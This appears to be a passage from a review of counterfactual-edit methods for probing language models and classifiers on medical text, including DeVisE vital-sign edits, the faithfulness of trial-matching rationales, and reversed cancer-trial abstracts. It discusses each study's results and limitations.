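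Of the 900 attempts, 228 (25.3 per cent) were valid. MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, reached 63.3 per cent, while the other five models had a combined rate of about 18 per cent. MedGemma had answered 87.1 per cent of the original questions correctly, so it often gave the right answer but could not construct a case for a different one. Earlier tests of self-generated counterfactuals showed the same kind of gap.

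The heparin question mentioned earlier is a good example because its answer follows from a formula. It asks for the first dose for a man who weighs 50 kilograms, and supplies the volume in which the drug spreads through the body and the concentration that the doctor wants to reach:

$$60\ \tfrac{\text{mL}}{\text{kg}} \times 50\ \text{kg} \times 0.5\ \tfrac{\text{units}}{\text{mL}} = 1{,}500\ \text{units}$$

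The target answer was 3,000 units. MedGemma raised the man's weight to 100 kilograms, which doubles the dose and makes the target correct, as anyone can check by hand. But doubling the concentration to 1 unit per milliliter would have worked equally well, and it is hard to say which change is smaller. The size of the change also depends on the list of answers. A man of 80 kilograms would need 2,400 units, which was not an option, so this smaller and more realistic change in weight could not count as a counterfactual.

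One failed attempt used the case of a young man whose symptoms and scan fit Crohn's disease. The edit was meant to change the model's answer to a tissue finding more typical of another bowel disease. GPT-4o mini changed the man to a woman, and its answer rightly stayed the same, because the patient's sex has no bearing on which tissue finding is most specific. The automated judge gave the edit 5 out of 5 for plausibility, higher than the heparin edit. This score only reflects whether such a patient could exist, so an irrelevant edit can still score highly.

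The validity figures may be too high. The models were told to give the target answer for the altered case, so a model might have given it just to follow instructions. Having the model answer in a new conversation that doesn't mention the target would remove this doubt. GPT-4o mini also judged 837 of the 900 attempts, although it was one of the six models under test, and no clinician checked its judgments.

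In a related task, GPT-4o was much worse than SHAP and integrated gradients at identifying which word pieces mattered to a classifier, even though it could test its edits on that classifier. *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model* (Zhou, Saha and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment, which used a classifier's judgements of whether 200 medical studies used rigorous methods. GPT-4o could mask any combination of word pieces, see the classifier's new probability and adjust its choices over ten rounds. The researchers then measured how much the prediction changed when they removed the pieces that GPT-4o had ranked highest. GPT-4o scored at most 0.029, compared with 0.222 for SHAP and 0.225 for integrated gradients, which adds up gradients between an empty text and the real one.

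The researchers tested attribution with an older model and deliberately included many borderline studies. Still, GPT-4o had plenty of direct evidence about the classifier and couldn't turn it into a reliable ranking. A program that records every trial and does the arithmetic seems safer for that part of the search.

### Changing the reasons that a model gives

When a language model rejects a patient for a clinical trial, it can also generate reasons for the decision. If the decision depended on those reasons, removing the facts they cite from the patient's record should change the decision. The trial-matching study *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* applied this test to several systems, using the rewritten patient records described earlier.

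The systems accepted the changed patients in only 26.6 to 65.0 per cent of cases. Some failures may be due to bad rewrites, since the clinician who audited a sample of the rewrites found about a fifth invalid. Even if every invalid rewrite had failed to change the decision, excluding them would raise the best result only to about 81 per cent and the worst to about 33 per cent.

An unchanged decision doesn't prove that the stated reason was false. Suppose poor kidney function and the wrong stage of cancer each make a patient ineligible, but the model's explanation includes only the kidneys. Correcting the kidney values leaves the patient ineligible, even though the stated reason was true. When the researchers prompted one system to list every change that would make the patient eligible, its rate rose from 48.9 to 57.7 per cent. Incomplete lists therefore seem to explain part of the problem,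 though probably not most of it.

The researchers' own system, VERDICT, uses a solver instead of a language model to decide whether a patient is eligible for a trial. Language models only translate the trial's rules and the patient's record into logical conditions. If the patient is ineligible, the solver finds the smallest set of conditions that would have to change. Changing those conditions always reverses the solver's decision, but the corresponding change to the written record may not if the translation is wrong. In a test on 363 pairs of patients and trials, the researchers traced ten wrong decisions to translation errors and 31 to assumptions about missing information. The approach works because trials have written rules. No such rules exist for a patient's risk of death, so a classifier has to learn to predict it from examples.

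You, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning*, used edits to the case to improve a diagnosis before the system gives it. Several copies of a language model play medical specialists. Each proposes a diagnosis $d$, picks out the findings that support it, and then negates, removes, replaces or otherwise alters them. The system measures how far the probability of the diagnosis falls:

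$$\Delta P = P(d \mid x) - P(d \mid x')$$

If editing a case to say that the patient has no fever lowers the probability of pneumonia from 0.7 to 0.3, the specialists can use this gap of 0.4 in their discussion. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the probability fell in 79 to 90 per cent of cases, depending on the dataset. These figures exclude cases in which the edit changed the model's diagnosis. Any edit to a case might make a model less confident, so a comparison with edits to randomly chosen findings would show how much of the fall depends on choosing the right findings.

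Two physicians compared 12 pairs of explanations, each with one from this system and one from a plain prompt. They trusted the system's reasoning more in 66.7 per cent of their comparisons and the plain prompt's in 16.7 per cent. They didn't assess the edited cases, so the result doesn't show whether those cases made medical sense.

### Preset edits in intensive-care notes

The largest experiment with preset edits is *DeVisE*. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues took the discharge summaries of 1,001 intensive-care patients and removed everything except what doctors knew at admission. They made 166,731 variants, each with one change, either to a vital sign or to the patient's age, sex or ethnicity. Eight language models predicted whether each patient would die in hospital and which of four ranges the length of stay would fall into. None of the models had been trained for either task.

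Every note also had a template version that contained only the patient's age, sex, ethnicity and vital signs. The table gives the average results for changes to vital signs. A prediction moved in the "right direction" if the estimated risk or length of stay rose when the vital sign entered a more severe range, and fell when it entered a less severe one.

| Prediction and type of note | Predictions flipped | Right direction |
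|---|---|---|
| Death, full notes | 4.4% | 67.1% |
| Death, templates | 21.9% | 87.9% |
| Length of stay, full notes | 3.4% | 65.2% |
| Length of stay, templates | 29.0% | 81.0% |

If the predictions had moved at random, about half would have moved in the right direction. The models therefore responded sensibly to the vital signs in the templates but much less reliably to those in the full notes.

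The models differed widely, which the averages don't show. When predicting deaths, Phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, flipped 0.9 per cent of its predictions in full notes and 32.4 per cent in templates. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B fell from 4.1 per cent in full notes to 1.6 per cent in templates. Its accuracy on the templates was 0.93, the same as predicting survival for everyone, since 7 per cent of the patients died. A model that gives nearly everyone the same label rarely changes its predictions, so its low flip rate doesn't show that it predicts well.

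Most of the models did poorly on both tasks. On full notes, their average accuracy at predicting death was 0.62, while predicting survival for every patient would have given 0.93. For length of stay, their average accuracy was 0.29, while guessing among four equally common ranges would have given 0.25. *DeVisE* therefore shows how general-purpose and medical language models respond to edits when they haven't been trained for the task. A classifier trained on thousands of such notes might behave differently.

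The flips also depend on how the new values were chosen. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues drew them evenly from each range, and the "very low" range for heart rate runs from 1 to 40 beats a minute. About half of the values drawn from it would be 20 or lower, and hardly any patients arrive with a heart rate that low. Some of the flips must come from such extreme values.

The definition of the right direction is also debatable. A systolic blood pressure (the upper value) of 120 to 139 counts as high, and the average for these patients was 129, so lowering it to 110 counts as an improvement. But intensive-care doctors often worry more about low blood pressure than about slightly raised pressure, and might not expect the risk to fall. A model's prediction could therefore have been reasonable even when it disagreed with the scoring.

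### Dilution or contradiction

Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues suggest that the other information in full notes dilutes the effect of the vital signs. They print an abridged note about a woman with advanced lung cancer who has also had a heart attack, a bypass operation and a stroke. She arrives short of breath with a heart rate of 94, which the edit raises to 120. The full note describes several serious diseases alongside the heart rate, whereas the template contains only a handful of facts.

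This could reduce the number of flips. Suppose, for example, that the higher heart rate always adds 0.8 to the score for death and the woman's history adds 3.

| Version | Score before | Score after | Probability before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template | −0.3 | 0.5 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Full note | 2.7 | 3.5 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The model gives the heart rate the same weight in the template and the full note. Only the template's prediction flips, because the full note started far from the decision boundary. A doctor might reason the same way about a patient who is already gravely ill, so a low flip rate in full notes isn't necessarily a fault.

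Simple dilution can't explain why so many predictions moved in the wrong direction. In the example, the probability still rises in the full note, only by less. For it to fall, the rest of the note must change how the model responds to the heart rate. Sometimes that is reasonable, since a heart rate of 55 means something different in a patient who takes a drug to slow the heart. Very small shifts may also have been little more than noise.

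The edited notes may also contradict themselves. Zurdo Tagliabue and colleagues changed only the number, so a full note may still say "tachycardic" after the edit, and the model may rely on that word. The templates contain no such wording. The printed part of the lung-cancer note does not contradict the new heart rate.

Sorting the existing full notes by whether they mention the changed vital sign elsewhere could help separate these explanations. If the models responded equally weakly in both groups, dilution would be the more likely cause. A weaker response in the notes with other mentions would suggest contradiction. A better test would be to edit every related statement in a sample of notes and see whether the response becomes stronger.

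*Beyond Accuracy* includes another preset edit that can cause contradictions. The researchers placed a phrase such as "A 45-year-old Black male" in front of exam questions, using six combinations of sex and ethnicity, and compared the answers with those to the plain question. The answer changed in 1,097 of 5,400 comparisons (20.3 per cent), but some of these changes may not reflect bias. The program inserted the age of 45 whenever the question didn't open with an age, so a case about a newborn could begin by describing a 45-year-old. Some answers may have changed because of such contradictions, and others because of ordinary variation between runs.

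### Reversing the result of a cancer trial

Editing every relevant statement can produce very different results. *Evidence Use and Identifier-Conditioned Prior Knowledge in Large Language Model Classification* (Windisch, Koechli and colleagues, 2026) used the abstracts of 250 cancer trials. The models had to classify each trial by whether it had met its primary endpoint, the main result it was set up to measure. The researchers created counterfactual versions by reversing the reported outcome and changing as little else as possible. They had to edit the results and conclusions of all 250 abstracts, as well as 13 titles and four descriptions of methods.

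The models' answers almost always matched the edited text. GPT-5.2 gave the reversed answer in 99 per cent of its valid responses, Gemini 3 Flash in 98 per cent and Claude Opus 4.5 in 96 per cent. On the original abstracts, all three were right 96 or 97 per cent of the time. GPT-5.2 did slightly better on the edited versions, perhaps because some edited sentences state the outcome more plainly than the originals.

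The researchers also tested whether the models relied on memory of the real abstracts, which are public. They added the original article's identifier to the edited abstract, so the text reported one outcome while the identifier belonged to a trial with the opposite outcome. GPT-5.2 stayed at 99 per cent, while Gemini and Claude each lost about one percentage point. When given only the identifier, the models were right 63 to 67 per cent of the time, little better than the 58 per cent from calling every trial positive. Memory of the trials seems to have had at most a small influence.

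Windisch and colleagues' experiment shows that a local edit can control the prediction when it concerns the decisive fact and the rest of the text agrees with it, so the mere presence of surrounding text doesn't cancel an edit's effect. The same models might still not respond properly to a new heart rate, because the edited sentences practically contain the answer, whereas a heart rate is one weak clue to whether a patient will die. The experiment also used newer models than *DeVisE* did, and research abstracts are much more orderly than hospital notes.

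### What each design can show

Benoit Cea's search flipped up to 99.7 per cent of the predictions, while the changes to vital signs in *DeVisE* flipped 4.4 per cent of the predictions of death in full notes. This difference doesn't show that the radiology classifier is less stable, because the search tries many edits on each report, whereas testers try each preset edit once per note and also count the notes that don't flip. The flip rate of preset edits therefore describes the model, at least for the values and notes that the testers chose.

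A search may also find a cause that nobody suspected, whereas *DeVisE* changes only nine facts about each patient. *DeVisE* found that vital signs seldom determine the prediction for a full note, but it didn't identify what does.

Preset edits are also poorly suited to explaining an individual patient's label. A doctor who wants to know why the classifier labeled the woman with lung cancer high-risk learns little from seeing that a different heart rate doesn't change the label. The doctor could try other edits, such as removing the cancer, but each one tests only a guess. Trying edits until one flips the label is a search by hand, with the same risk of finding one that flips it by accident.

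The two designs can be combined. A search can supply an edit, which testers can then repeat on many texts, as Wu and colleagues did with negation. If Benoit Cea's classifier really did respond to the change from *coronarios* to *costarios*, for example, testers could make the same change in every report that mentions the coronary arteries. If only two classifications in a thousand flipped, the original flip was an accident of one report, but if 300 did, the classifier would have a serious flaw that nobody had thought to look for.

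Preset edits are also easier for clinicians to review. A doctor could examine the nine kinds of change in *DeVisE*, set sensible limits for the new values and check a sample of notes for contradictions. A search produces a different edit for every report, often with many altered words, so approving one edit is little evidence that the next is sound. Reviewing Benoit Cea's 1,000 reports at three minutes each would take a radiologist 50 hours. That may be why the clinicians in these studies judged synthetic records, lists of codes or written explanations. None of the studies reports whether a clinician thought an edited hospital note could describe a real patient.
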